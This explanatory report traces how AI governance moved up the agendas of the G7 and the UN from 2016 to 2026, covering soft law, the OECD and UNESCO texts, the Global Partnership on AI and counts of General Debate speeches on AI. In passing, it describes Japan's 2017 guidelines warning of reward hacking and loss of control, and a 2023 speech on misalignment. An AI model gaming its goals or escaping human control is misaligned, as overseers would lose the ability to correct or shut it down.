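# How AI governance rose on the agendas of the UN and the G7 in the early 2020s

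## What are the UN and the G7, and what does a place on their agendas mean?

AI governance is the work of making rules, standards and institutions for how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it happens within individual countries. Since the mid-2010s, governments have also worked on it together in bodies that include the United Nations (UN), to which nearly every state belongs, and the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of rich democracies. Until 2022, both bodies left AI mostly to ministers, specialised agencies and expert groups. From 2023, presidents and prime ministers dealt with it themselves, the UN's Security Council and General Assembly took it up, and attention shifted towards the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of what the two bodies agree on AI is not binding, and the significance of a place on their agendas depends on how each body works.

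### The G7

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union (EU) also takes part, represented by the president of the European Commission, its executive, and the president of the European Council, where the leaders of its member states meet. Leaders of six of the seven countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, outside Paris, to coordinate economic policy after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined the next year. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it for annexing Crimea. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, the seven countries accounted for about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025.

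The G7 has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2026). No treaty set it up, and no member can force another to keep a promise. The usual case for taking it seriously, made in the German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven*, is that its members together have enough political and economic weight that other countries and international organisations look to its decisions, even though these have no legal force.

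The G7 has no permanent staff, so much depends on which member holds the presidency, which runs from January to December. That country sets the priorities, hosts the meetings and pays for them. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. A subject that one host cares about can get little attention under the next, so one year of prominence on the agenda is weak evidence of lasting interest.

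Officials and ministers do most of the G7's work. Each leader has a personal representative, called a sherpa after the guides who help climbers to a summit. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The G7* says the sherpas do most of the preparation. Ministers also hold their own meetings, according to *What is the G7 and how does it operate?*, an explainer from Germany's development ministry (BMZ). In 2026 France ran seven ministerial tracks, including one for the digital sector, and almost 60 working groups. A statement from digital ministers shows that a subject has reached the people responsible for it. The leaders meet only once a year, for two or three days, so a subject on their agenda has had to compete for time with wars, trade and public finances.

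A G7 summit normally ends with a communiqué, a public text to which all the leaders agree. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counted 19,795 words in the one issued at Apulia, Italy, in 2024. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, to which Kirton belongs, counted 465 separate promises in it. In 2025 and 2026 the leaders published no joint communiqué, which the Council on Foreign Relations sees as a symptom of deep divisions on policy. They instead issued shorter statements on single subjects, nine of them at Evian in 2026. This makes a summit's priorities somewhat easier to identify, because readers can see which subjects have their own statements.

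### The UN bodies that matter for AI

The Charter of the United Nations, the treaty that founded the organisation in 1945, gives different powers to different organs. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, but it can only make recommendations to states. UNA-UK, a British association that follows the UN's work, describes the Assembly's resolutions as non-binding but as reflecting the weight of world opinion. However, the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* explains that states negotiate most resolutions informally and then adopt them without a vote. Adoption without a vote shows that no government objected strongly enough to ask for one, not that all 193 governments wanted the text.

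The Assembly has real power over the UN itself, since it approves the budget and can create new subsidiary bodies. An Assembly resolution cannot require a state or a company to test an AI model, but it can set up a panel of scientists to report on AI, as one did in August 2025. The Assembly's agenda is so long that six main committees divide the items among them, so a place on it is not a great distinction.

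The Assembly opens its session each September with the General Debate, in which every member state may speak about whatever it considers important. In *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) collected 7,314 of these speeches from 1970 to 2014. Heads of state or government gave roughly four in ten, and deputy leaders and foreign ministers gave most of the others. The speeches don't lead to a vote, so governments face less pressure from allies and donors than they do when they vote on resolutions. A Finnish diplomat told the researchers that the debate was the one place where states could speak their mind.

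Speeches in the debate also commit governments to little. Baturo and colleagues point out that governments use them to send signals and to shape how others see them. Their example is Barack Obama, who took a hard line on Iran's nuclear programme in the 2012 debate and a conciliatory one in 2013, when American and Iranian officials were holding secret talks. The average speech in 2014 had about 50 sentences, so a government would have to leave out other material to give ten of them to AI, but almost none to include AI in a list of modern challenges.

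The Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The Council's main responsibility is international peace and security, so a subject like AI has to bear on these to reach its agenda. Its powers go well beyond the Assembly's. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force where it finds a threat to the peace.

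A Security Council meeting on a topic is a far smaller step than a decision about it. The Council's presidency passes to a different member every month, and presidents commonly use their month to hold "signature events" on topics they choose. Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods* lists one such event that South Korea planned for its September presidency and two that Russia planned for October. A debate of this kind may reflect the president's priorities more than those of the other fourteen members.

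The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and has no vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council. The office's influence comes from raising subjects. Article 99 of the Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring before the Security Council any matter that may threaten peace. The Secretary-General also reports to the Assembly every year and can gather experts, as António Guterres did in October 2023 when he appointed an advisory body on AI.

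Besides these organs, the UN system includes specialised agencies. States founded each of them by a separate agreement, and each has its own field and governing bodies. The two that matter most for AI are UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with communications technology. The Assembly can make recommendations to coordinate the agencies' work but does not run it. Education and science ministries may do all the negotiating on a UNESCO text about AI, so its adoption by member states is not evidence that any head of government considered the issue.

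### Soft law, and which AI

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, usually after their parliaments or governments have ratified it. Soft law consists of agreed principles, codes and resolutions that guide conduct without that legal force. Nearly everything the UN and the G7 have produced on AI is soft law. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, which is expressly non-binding and lets each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is also soft law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the UN, the G7 and the EU, has drawn up a treaty, a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which countries outside Europe may also join.

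Soft law appeals to governments because they can agree on it quickly and sign it without first settling what their own laws will require. They can also abandon it with few consequences. Governments negotiate differently when a text is binding. Natorski reports that the United States asked for the most sensitive talks on the Council of Europe convention to be held behind closed doors because it did not want states' positions made public.

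Which AI a text is about matters just as much. The term AI covers software that sorts job applications or analyzes medical scans as well as the systems behind chatbots. Generative AI produces text, images, computer code or other content, and it became familiar to the public through OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which systems count changes as the technology advances. G7 texts of 2023 use the term "advanced AI systems". Generative AI and frontier AI overlap, but some systems, such as a small image generator running on a laptop, are generative AI and not frontier AI.

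Governments' usual concerns about AI in general are bias, privacy and jobs. But at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, they warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI, in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. A body can discuss the first set of concerns at length without addressing the second. In 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI, mostly about helping businesses and public services to adopt it, but Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* found the governance of leading models mostly absent from that year's discussions.

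### Five signs of priority

Governments can mention a subject without giving anything up, so evidence that they prioritize it has to come from things that take their time or money or limit their freedom to act. Outsiders can observe five such things.

| Sign | At the G7 | At the UN |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders discuss the subject, and not only ministers | It comes up at the yearly summit | Presidents and prime ministers raise it in the General Debate |
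| It gets a session of its own | A summit session on it | A Security Council signature event or a thematic debate in the Assembly |
| It gets a document of its own | A separate leaders' statement | A resolution on that subject |
| Governments create a standing body for it | A council or group that outlasts one presidency | A subsidiary organ of the Assembly |
| Someone checks what governments promised | Progress reports or outside scoring | Reports on how states have acted on a recommendation |

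A topic that G7 ministers discuss may not reach the leaders' agenda. In 2016 Japan's communications minister proposed eight principles for AI to the other G7 ministers responsible for information technology, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The G7 leaders made 342 commitments at their summit in Japan that year, none of them on AI, according to Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025).

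Sessions and documents do not always go together. At Evian in 2026 the leaders spent their last session meeting the heads of major AI companies, but none of the nine statements they published was about AI as such. The closest was a call for children's safety online. The reverse happened at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018, when the leaders issued a separate "common vision" for AI. It contains 23 of the 24 AI commitments that Kirton counts at that summit. The next four summits produced two AI commitments in total. A separate document is therefore good evidence of priority only for the year in which it appears.

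Standing bodies are better evidence, because they need staff and money and the next presidency inherits them. The French Foreign Ministry credits the G7 with creating one such body, the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering internationally. But standing bodies can also weaken. Canada and France led the founding of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and by 2024, after trouble over its budget and mandate, its members had tied it more closely to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that advises on economic policy.

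Checking is the rarest of the five and the easiest to misread. The scores commentators quote most often come from the G7 Research Group, which is independent of the governments it grades. It gives each member +1 for full compliance with a promise, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then converts the average to a percentage, with 0 becoming 50 percent. For the year after the Apulia summit, it assessed 20 commitments and found average compliance of 92 percent. The AI pledge covered in its *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) was to make AI foster inclusiveness and equal opportunity in the world of work. Seven of the eight members, counting the EU, received full marks and France received a 0, for a score of 94 percent. That score is fair for what it measures, but it does not measure whether anyone was keeping promises about frontier models.

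A mention in a summit declaration can mean very little. At their 2021 summit in Cornwall, England, the G7 leaders declared that they would "aim to rally all partners" around an open and human-centric approach to AI, and that they looked forward to a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI in Paris that November. This is the only AI commitment that Kirton finds in the text, and it appears in the middle of a long paragraph on technical standards. It assigned no tasks to ministers and provided no funding. It still scored 94 percent for compliance, though it is unclear what would have counted as failing to comply.

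The same communiqué has a separate section on gender equality. In it, the leaders set a target of 40 million more girls in school by 2026 in poorer countries, pledged at least $2.75 billion to a global education fund, made their advisory council on gender equality a permanent part of every presidency, and asked for yearly monitoring of their commitments. A year later, at Elmau in Germany, the G7 leaders endorsed a dashboard of gender gaps with annual updates. By Kirton's count, they made no commitments on AI there. AI next appeared at Hiroshima in May 2023, with a different kind of wording. The leaders instructed their ministers to set up a working group and to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year.

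## What did the UN and the G7 do about AI before 2023?

By the end of 2021 the G7, the OECD and UNESCO had each agreed texts on AI, and 15 founding members had set up an international partnership of AI experts. Governments were mostly thinking of software for businesses, factories and public services, and they worried mostly about jobs, privacy and bias. The main exception was a set of Japanese proposals from 2016 and 2017 about keeping AI under human control, which the other G7 governments discussed but never adopted.

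### Japan's principles, 2016–2017

Before Japan hosted the G7 in 2016, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe urged his government to develop AI policies that could become the basis for a global standard, according to CAIDP. Japan had its first opportunity to promote such policies that April in Takamatsu, when the G7 ministers for information and communications technology met for the first time in 21 years. Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight AI research and development principles there. *Proposed Principles in "AI R&D Guideline"*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists them as transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability meant that humans should be able to control AI systems connected to networks. The paper proposed only that governments begin discussing a guideline for researchers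 and developers.

Takaichi told reporters afterwards that AI was expected to match human intelligence some day, and that the G7 should develop principles for it with the OECD and the ITU. The British, EU, Italian, American and German representatives then gave their impressions of the meeting. They talked about internet access, data flows, cybersecurity and digital industry, and none of them mentioned AI, according to the transcript (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa, Joint Press Conference*, 2016).

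The G7 ministers' joint declaration (2016) mentions AI in one of its 34 paragraphs, in a list of technologies the ministers promised to encourage, along with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics. Japanese officials later wrote that the G7 countries had agreed at their Takamatsu meeting to keep leading the discussion of AI principles. The declaration does not record this, so it was at most an informal understanding.

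Japan kept working on the idea. In July 2017 the Conference toward AI Network Society, a group of experts convened by the communications ministry, published its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*, written for talks at the G7 and the OECD. The draft added a ninth principle, on making AI systems work together, and explained each principle. The experts mainly had in mind narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks, but they wrote their definition so that it could also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have something like the full range of human abilities.

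The comments on controllability resemble what AI safety researchers were writing at the time. The experts named loss of control as a risk and warned of reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its assigned goal without doing what its developers intended. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They advised developers to test systems in a closed environment before release, and to check whether humans or other trustworthy AI systems could monitor them, disconnect them from networks or shut them down.

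The same experts described the guidelines as non-binding soft law and thought binding rules inappropriate while the technology was still developing. They also left out work done inside secure laboratories, partly out of respect for academic freedom. If a company had trained a dangerous model, the guidelines would have covered it only once the company connected the model to a network.

Little of this reached the G7's own texts. When the ministers for technology and industry met in Turin that September, their main declaration was about the "Next Production Revolution", their term for the use of digital technology in manufacturing. In an annex on AI, the G7 ministers (2017) credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate and acknowledged that economic, ethical and legal questions needed research. Safety comes last in the annex's list of nine topics for discussion, after growth, jobs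 and productivity. The ministers promised more dialogue, with support from the OECD.

### Charlevoix, 2018

Canada made AI a theme of its 2018 G7 presidency, mainly in relation to work. At a meeting in Montreal that March, G7 ministers set up a task force on the future of work, and Canada announced up to 500 student placements in AI, according to the *Chairs’ Summary* (2018).

G7 leaders took up AI at their Charlevoix summit in June 2018. The *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* was one of eight declarations they issued alongside the communiqué. Its 12 numbered commitments cover retraining for workers, AI for small companies, the involvement of women and marginalised groups in developing AI, support for unpaid caregivers, data protection, and opposition to forced technology transfer.

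The leaders promised to promote industry research on AI safety and to foster initiatives that give guidance on human intervention in AI decisions. They also encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for digital security. But their main concern was to get people to trust AI enough to use it, and they did not discuss severe harm or AI that escapes human control. They set no deadlines and promised no money.

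### The OECD principles, 2019

The OECD was a convenient place for the next step because it included all the G7 countries, had held meetings on AI in 2016 and 2017, and could produce a text that many more governments would sign. In 2018 it brought together a group of experts from governments, business, civil society and universities. The OECD's list of the group's members includes officials from Russia and Singapore, which were not OECD members.

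The experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background note to the OECD (2019) recommendation. The OECD's committee on digital policy turned their work into a draft recommendation and approved it in March. Ministers adopted it in May. All 36 OECD members signed, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

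The recommendation is not legally binding. It has five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
- People should be able to understand when they are dealing with AI and challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- Those who develop and run them should be accountable.

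Five further recommendations ask governments to invest in research, support digital infrastructure, create suitable policies, prepare workers and cooperate internationally.

The OECD's 2019 text defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition fits loan-scoring programs better than essay-writing ones. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, the OECD added content to the outputs listed in the definition.

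CAIDP considers Japan's eight principles "very similar" to those of the OECD, and Japan presented its draft guidelines to the expert group. Both sets include transparency, security, safety and accountability. The main difference is controllability. The OECD's 2019 text asks for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination" and says systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks, even when misused. But it has no separate principle on human control and no advice about shutting systems down. The OECD didn't add until 2024 that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

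A month after the OECD adopted its principles, Japan hosted the summit of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The leaders welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's, according to Interoperable Europe's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This gave the principles the support of China, which had not signed the OECD text. That support committed China to little, since the G20 principles are also non-binding and let each government decide what "trustworthy" AI means in practice.

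### From an expert panel to the Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada wanted an institution as well as principles. President Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel of experts when he released France's AI strategy in March 2018, and he and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a joint effort two days before the Charlevoix declarations. According to the United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science for governments. The two countries hoped a shared account of the facts would make it easier to agree on policy, as the IPCC's reports had before the Paris Agreement.

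Under the proposed mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would have written reports and assessments to guide AI policy when its members requested them. The suggested themes included privacy, trust, the future of work and human rights. The list, which was only illustrative, did not include severe accidents or loss of control.

After the G7's digital ministers met in Paris in May 2019, the G7's *Chair’s Summary* recorded interest in the panel from Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, the EU, India and New Zealand, but not from the United States, which had representatives at the meeting. The Associated Press reported in Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020) that the Trump administration had objected that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation.

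By the Biarritz summit in August 2019, the panel had become a "Global Partnership on AI". In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders of the G7, Australia, Chile, India and South Africa "acknowledge" the partnership as an initiative proposed by Canada and France, but do not endorse it or promise to join. Two of the document's eight paragraphs cover AI, and the dangers the leaders name are uneven economic effects and possible harm to privacy and democracy.

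The United States changed its position in May 2020, when it held the G7 presidency. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave two reasons. He said Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the UN. He also said the partnership's scope had changed, telling the Associated Press that the Americans had worked hard to establish that it would neither set standards nor make policy.

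It is unclear how much France and Canada gave up. The mandate they had published gave the panel no power to set standards, so the Americans may have obtained a reassurance more than a concession. But the emphasis did move from assessments meant to guide policy to research and pilot projects by the partnership's experts. The OECD (2020) described the partnership's purpose as being to "bridge the gap between theory and practice".

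The G7's planned summit for 2020 never took place because of the pandemic, and science ministers launched the partnership in a G7 declaration on COVID-19 (2020). It was only one of five actions in the declaration, alongside sharing research data and supercomputers, and its first task was to help with the pandemic. The 15 founding members included India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, co-chaired the working group on responsible AI.

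G7 leaders gave AI little attention in the next two years. The 2021 Cornwall summit produced only the single sentence about rallying partners, and the 2022 Elmau summit produced no commitment on AI. The G7's privacy regulators were more specific in 2021, when they called for "red lines" against AI systems that are incompatible with fundamental rights, according to CAIDP. But their statement was about data protection and did not commit their governments.

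### The United Nations, 2017–2021

The UN's agencies and Secretary-General did most of its early work on AI. In June 2017 the ITU held the first AI for Good summit in Geneva with the XPRIZE Foundation. The summit, which became a regular event, brought together companies, researchers and UN agencies to look for uses of AI in health, education and poverty reduction, but governments did not negotiate rules there.

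That September, in his first speech as Secretary-General to the General Assembly's yearly gathering of leaders, António Guterres listed the main threats facing the world. He put AI under the "dark side of innovation", together with cyberwar and genetic engineering. He said AI could transform lives for the better, but could also have dramatic effects on jobs, global security and the fabric of societies. He warned that these technologies could do "incalculable damage" if people handled them irresponsibly, and that governments were not prepared. No G7 leaders' text of the period contains as strong a warning. Few of the leaders in the hall took up the subject. Peltz (2023) recalled for the Associated Press, in *Artificial intelligence is on the world's mind*, that AI got "barely a mention" at these gatherings until a few years before 2023.

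Guterres then asked outsiders for advice. In 2018 he appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Its 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, was mainly about internet access, human rights online and how governments should cooperate on digital technology. On AI, the panel recommended that the decisions of autonomous systems be explainable and that humans remain accountable for them. It also said that no one should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, which diplomats were already debating in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons.

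Guterres responded in June 2020 with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. It counted more than 160 sets of AI principles worldwide and noted that developing countries had little part in most of the discussions. Guterres also announced in it that he would set up an advisory body on global AI cooperation, but he did not do so until October 2023. This suggests that AI was not urgent for the UN in the meantime, even if the pandemic explains some of the delay.

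The UN system's most detailed text came from UNESCO. In November 2019 its member states asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and in 2020 its Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 experts to draft one. They consulted the public and governments on their drafts, and government representatives negotiated the final wording in the spring and summer of 2021. UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted the recommendation in November 2021. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, took no part in the decision because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

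The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is much broader than the OECD's text. It sets out four values and ten principles, and advises governments in 11 policy areas, including data, the environment, gender, culture, education and health. It asks governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems and to report regularly on what they have done. Some provisions are surprisingly firm for soft law. The Recommendation says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that states should not give AI systems legal personality. It also says that a human should have the final say in decisions that are hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

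UNESCO's definition of AI covers any system that processes information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, so it would include today's general-purpose models. But the negotiators were thinking about how organisations use AI on people. They wrote nothing specific about models with dangerous capabilities or systems that resist correction.

*Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's September 2021 report on the UN's future, gave AI even less space. He proposed a Global Digital Compact among governments, companies and civil society, and suggested that it might promote regulation of AI in line with shared values. He also called for limits on autonomous weapons. He asked for more work on "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" in a general proposal about preparing for disasters, separate from the passage on AI.

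### How marginal was AI?

In *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, written for the G7 Research Group, Rapson (2024) says that AI governance "seemingly emerged overnight" and first featured prominently on the G7's agenda at Hiroshima in 2023. The leaders had already issued a separate declaration on AI at Charlevoix in 2018, but it was one of eight issued that day, and their interest did not last.

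The other signs that AI was a priority are mixed. AI did not clearly get its own leaders' session in these years; at Biarritz it was part of a broader discussion on digital technology. The Global Partnership was a standing body, but ministers launched it and it had no authority over anyone. At the UN, the Security Council held no formal meeting on AI, and the General Assembly adopted no resolution devoted to it. UNESCO's recommendation is the strongest evidence that AI was a priority, though heads of government may not have been involved in it.

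Outsiders did check at least one promise. At Biarritz the leaders had said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", mainly by sharing research and best practices. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave full marks to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, though this pledge, like the Cornwall one, would have been difficult to break.

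"Marginal" is therefore a fair description of AI's place on the agendas of leaders and of the UN's main political bodies, with 2018 as a partial exception at the G7. It is a poor description of the OECD's and UNESCO's work. Severe harm was marginal almost everywhere:

| Text | Who stood behind it | AI it dealt with | Severe or uncontrolled harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takamatsu declaration, 2016 | G7 ministers | One of several new technologies | None mentioned |
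| Japan's draft guidelines, 2017 | Japanese experts | Mainly narrow AI, with room for AGI | Loss of control, reward hacking, shutdown |
| Turin annex, 2017 | G7 ministers | AI in industry and services | None; safety is one word in a list |
| Charlevoix Common Vision, 2018 | G7 leaders | AI in business and work | None; general references to safety and misuse |
| OECD recommendation, 2019 | Ministers of 42 countries | Systems that predict, recommend or decide | "Unreasonable" safety risks only |
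| Biarritz Strategy, 2019 | Leaders of the G7 and four other countries | AI in general | None mentioned |
| Digital cooperation panel, 2019 | Experts chosen by Guterres | Autonomous systems | Life-and-death decisions by machines |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 member states | Any system resembling intelligent behaviour | Irreversible and life-and-death decisions |
| *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Guterres | AI in general, autonomous weapons | Only in connection with weapons |

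The heads of scientific societies made the same omission. Before Biarritz, they issued a declaration on AI and society, and the worries that CAIDP quotes from it are employment, confidentiality, privacy, ethical values and trust in results. Governments did believe, well before 2023, that AI would change the world. As Natorski points out, the OECD's 2019 recommendation already described AI as having "pervasive, far-reaching and global implications". But governments did not think that the systems themselves might become dangerous soon.

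The earlier work saved time later. When the G7 turned to generative AI at Hiroshima in 2023, the leaders told their ministers to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership, and the guiding principles that followed explicitly built on the OECD's. The advisory body Guterres set up in October 2023 was the one he had announced in 2020, and UN members agreed the Global Digital Compact in 2024, three years after he proposed it. Some of the same people were involved. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy in 2023, helped run the secretariat of the 2018 panel on digital cooperation, and Bengio went on to lead the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. The idea of an IPCC for AI also returned, this time at the UN, when the General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025.

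## How much did attention to AI grow, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Five delegations raised AI in the General Debate in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 128 of 194 in September 2026. Khalilur Rahman, the General Assembly's president, gave both figures when he closed the 2026 debate, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). He added that more delegations had spoken about AI than about climate change or human rights.

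Other people have also counted speeches and summit promises on AI, but not all of them counted the same thing. The UN figures are good evidence that many more governments now mention AI, but not of how much it matters to them. The G7 figures are poor evidence of any trend because they depend so heavily on the counting method and on how much else the leaders promised each year.

### How many speakers raised AI

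Natorski writes that AI was mentioned twice in the 2017 debate. The number probably comes from Guterres. According to the Digital Watch Observatory, which is run by the diplomatic training organisation Diplo, he told the 2023 debate that when he brought up AI in 2017, "only two other leaders even uttered the term". Including Guterres, that makes three speakers, which matches Peltz's count in the Associated Press article that Quartz republished.

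Diplo's researchers recalled in the Digital Watch Observatory's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* that only a few countries, such as the Philippines and Rwanda, had mentioned AI in 2022, which is consistent with Rahman's count of five. In the Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*, they counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI in 2023. Diplo's software drafted the summaries behind this count, and its staff then refined them.

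The count of 39 seems about right. Diplo also listed which country said what, in the Digital Watch Observatory's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), and that list has 40 delegations under AI, besides Guterres. It omits China, which wanted the UN to be the main channel for agreeing AI rules, as well as Namibia and East Timor, which Peltz names among the countries that raised AI. But it includes Antigua and Barbuda only for its remarks on autonomous weapons.

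For 2024, the Digital Watch Observatory's *79th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 79)* (2024) lists 31 delegations under AI and about ten more that raised it in connection with other subjects, but gives no total. Either growth was slow that year or the list is incomplete. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, found that the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan, humanitarian emergencies, climate and development dominated the week, and that AI was also a key topic.

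In 2025 Diplo counted arguments rather than speakers. Its software found 1,281 distinct arguments in the speeches, 297 of them (23 percent) on AI and digital issues, a category that includes matters such as the digital divide, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025). The results contain errors. The same three-sentence argument about AI and development appears word for word under both Costa Rica and Latvia, and a remark by Israel about offering its technology to Arab and Muslim countries appears twice, under different headings.

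| Year | Speakers who raised AI | Share of speakers | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | Under 2% | Guterres, Peltz |
| 2022 | 5 | 3% | Rahman |
| 2023 | 39 | 20% | Diplo |
| 2024 | At least 40 | At least 21% | Names in Diplo's list |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | Diplo counted arguments |
| 2026 | 128 | 66% | Rahman |

The shares for 2017 to 2024 assume about 190 speakers a year. None of these sources has a figure for 2018 to 2021, so a small rise and fall in those years could have gone unrecorded.

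The biggest uncertainty is over Rahman's two numbers, because UN News did not explain how his staff arrived at them. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, repeats the numbers from his speech, so it is not an independent check. Still, no plausible counting error would erase the increase. Even if his staff missed ten delegations in 2022 and wrongly included 30 in 2026, the share would have risen from 8 percent to about half.

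The increase also can't be due to a few rich countries. *Topology Analysis of International Networks Based on Debates in the United Nations* (2017) describes the debate as one of the few chances smaller and less powerful states have to make their positions known. AI came up in 128 speeches, so many of the governments that mentioned it must have had no leading AI company and no seat at the G7.

### AI or digital technology in general?

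From 2022 to 2023, the number of speakers on AI rose about eightfold while the number of countries addressing digital issues stayed at 91, so a general rise in governments' attention to technology cannot explain this first jump. Diplo counted 91 countries and the EU addressing digital issues in 2022, and 94 speakers in 2023, made up of 91 countries, Guterres, the Holy See and the EU.

Attention to digital technology rose earlier, in years when AI hardly came up. Natorski's figure for digital technology went from 47 in 2017 to 94 in 2022. He describes both numbers as mentions, but 94 is the number of speakers, and 47 probably is too. One speaker can use a word many times, and "digital" and its compounds alone came up 125 times in the 2022 speeches.

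By 2023 AI was the second most common digital subject, behind digital development (44 speeches) and well ahead of cybersecurity (23). But most speakers dealt with it briefly. All digital subjects together took up 2.51 percent of that year's speech text. About half of the speakers raised at least one of them, so digital subjects filled around 5 percent of a typical speech that mentioned them, or two or three sentences out of 50.

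The UN's communications department also used AI to analyse the speeches that 178 leaders and ministers gave in 2023. The main subjects were climate, development and peace, according to UN News' *AI reveals world’s top 3 universal concerns*. AI featured prominently only in speeches from the group of Western European and other mostly rich states. A fifth of speakers mentioned AI that year, but it was not yet one of the main subjects worldwide. Rahman's comparison with climate change and human rights suggests that this had changed by 2026, although more delegations could have mentioned AI than climate change while spending less time on it.

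### What governments said in 2023

Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, spent most of his speech on AI. He said that frontier AI could surpass people's collective intelligence and defy their understanding, and that the main risks were "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He mentioned biological threats, cyberattacks and losing control of the machines, and quoted a statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also claimed that AI could improve or even solve every problem the Assembly had discussed. He was also promoting the summit that Britain would host at Bletchley Park that November.

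Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned of AI-driven wars and of self-taught machines that could eventually control humans. He then listed possible benefits, from longer lives to an end to scarcity. Malta was the most dismissive of such warnings. It blamed "deluded media headlines" for spreading fear of machines taking over, and pointed to six Maltese pilot projects in areas such as healthcare and traffic management. Still, it wanted more international cooperation on AI.

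Most of the others worried about more immediate harms. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, feared that AI would replace human intellect at work and called for ethical rules for algorithms. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, told the Assembly about a mother who had gone to the police because boys at her daughter's school had used AI to make pornographic images of the girl. Germany warned that AI would deepen inequality if only rich countries had access to it, and Indonesia, Morocco and Nicaragua also asked for a fairer share. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said AI was not the immediate focus for many because the climate crisis was taking up all their attention.

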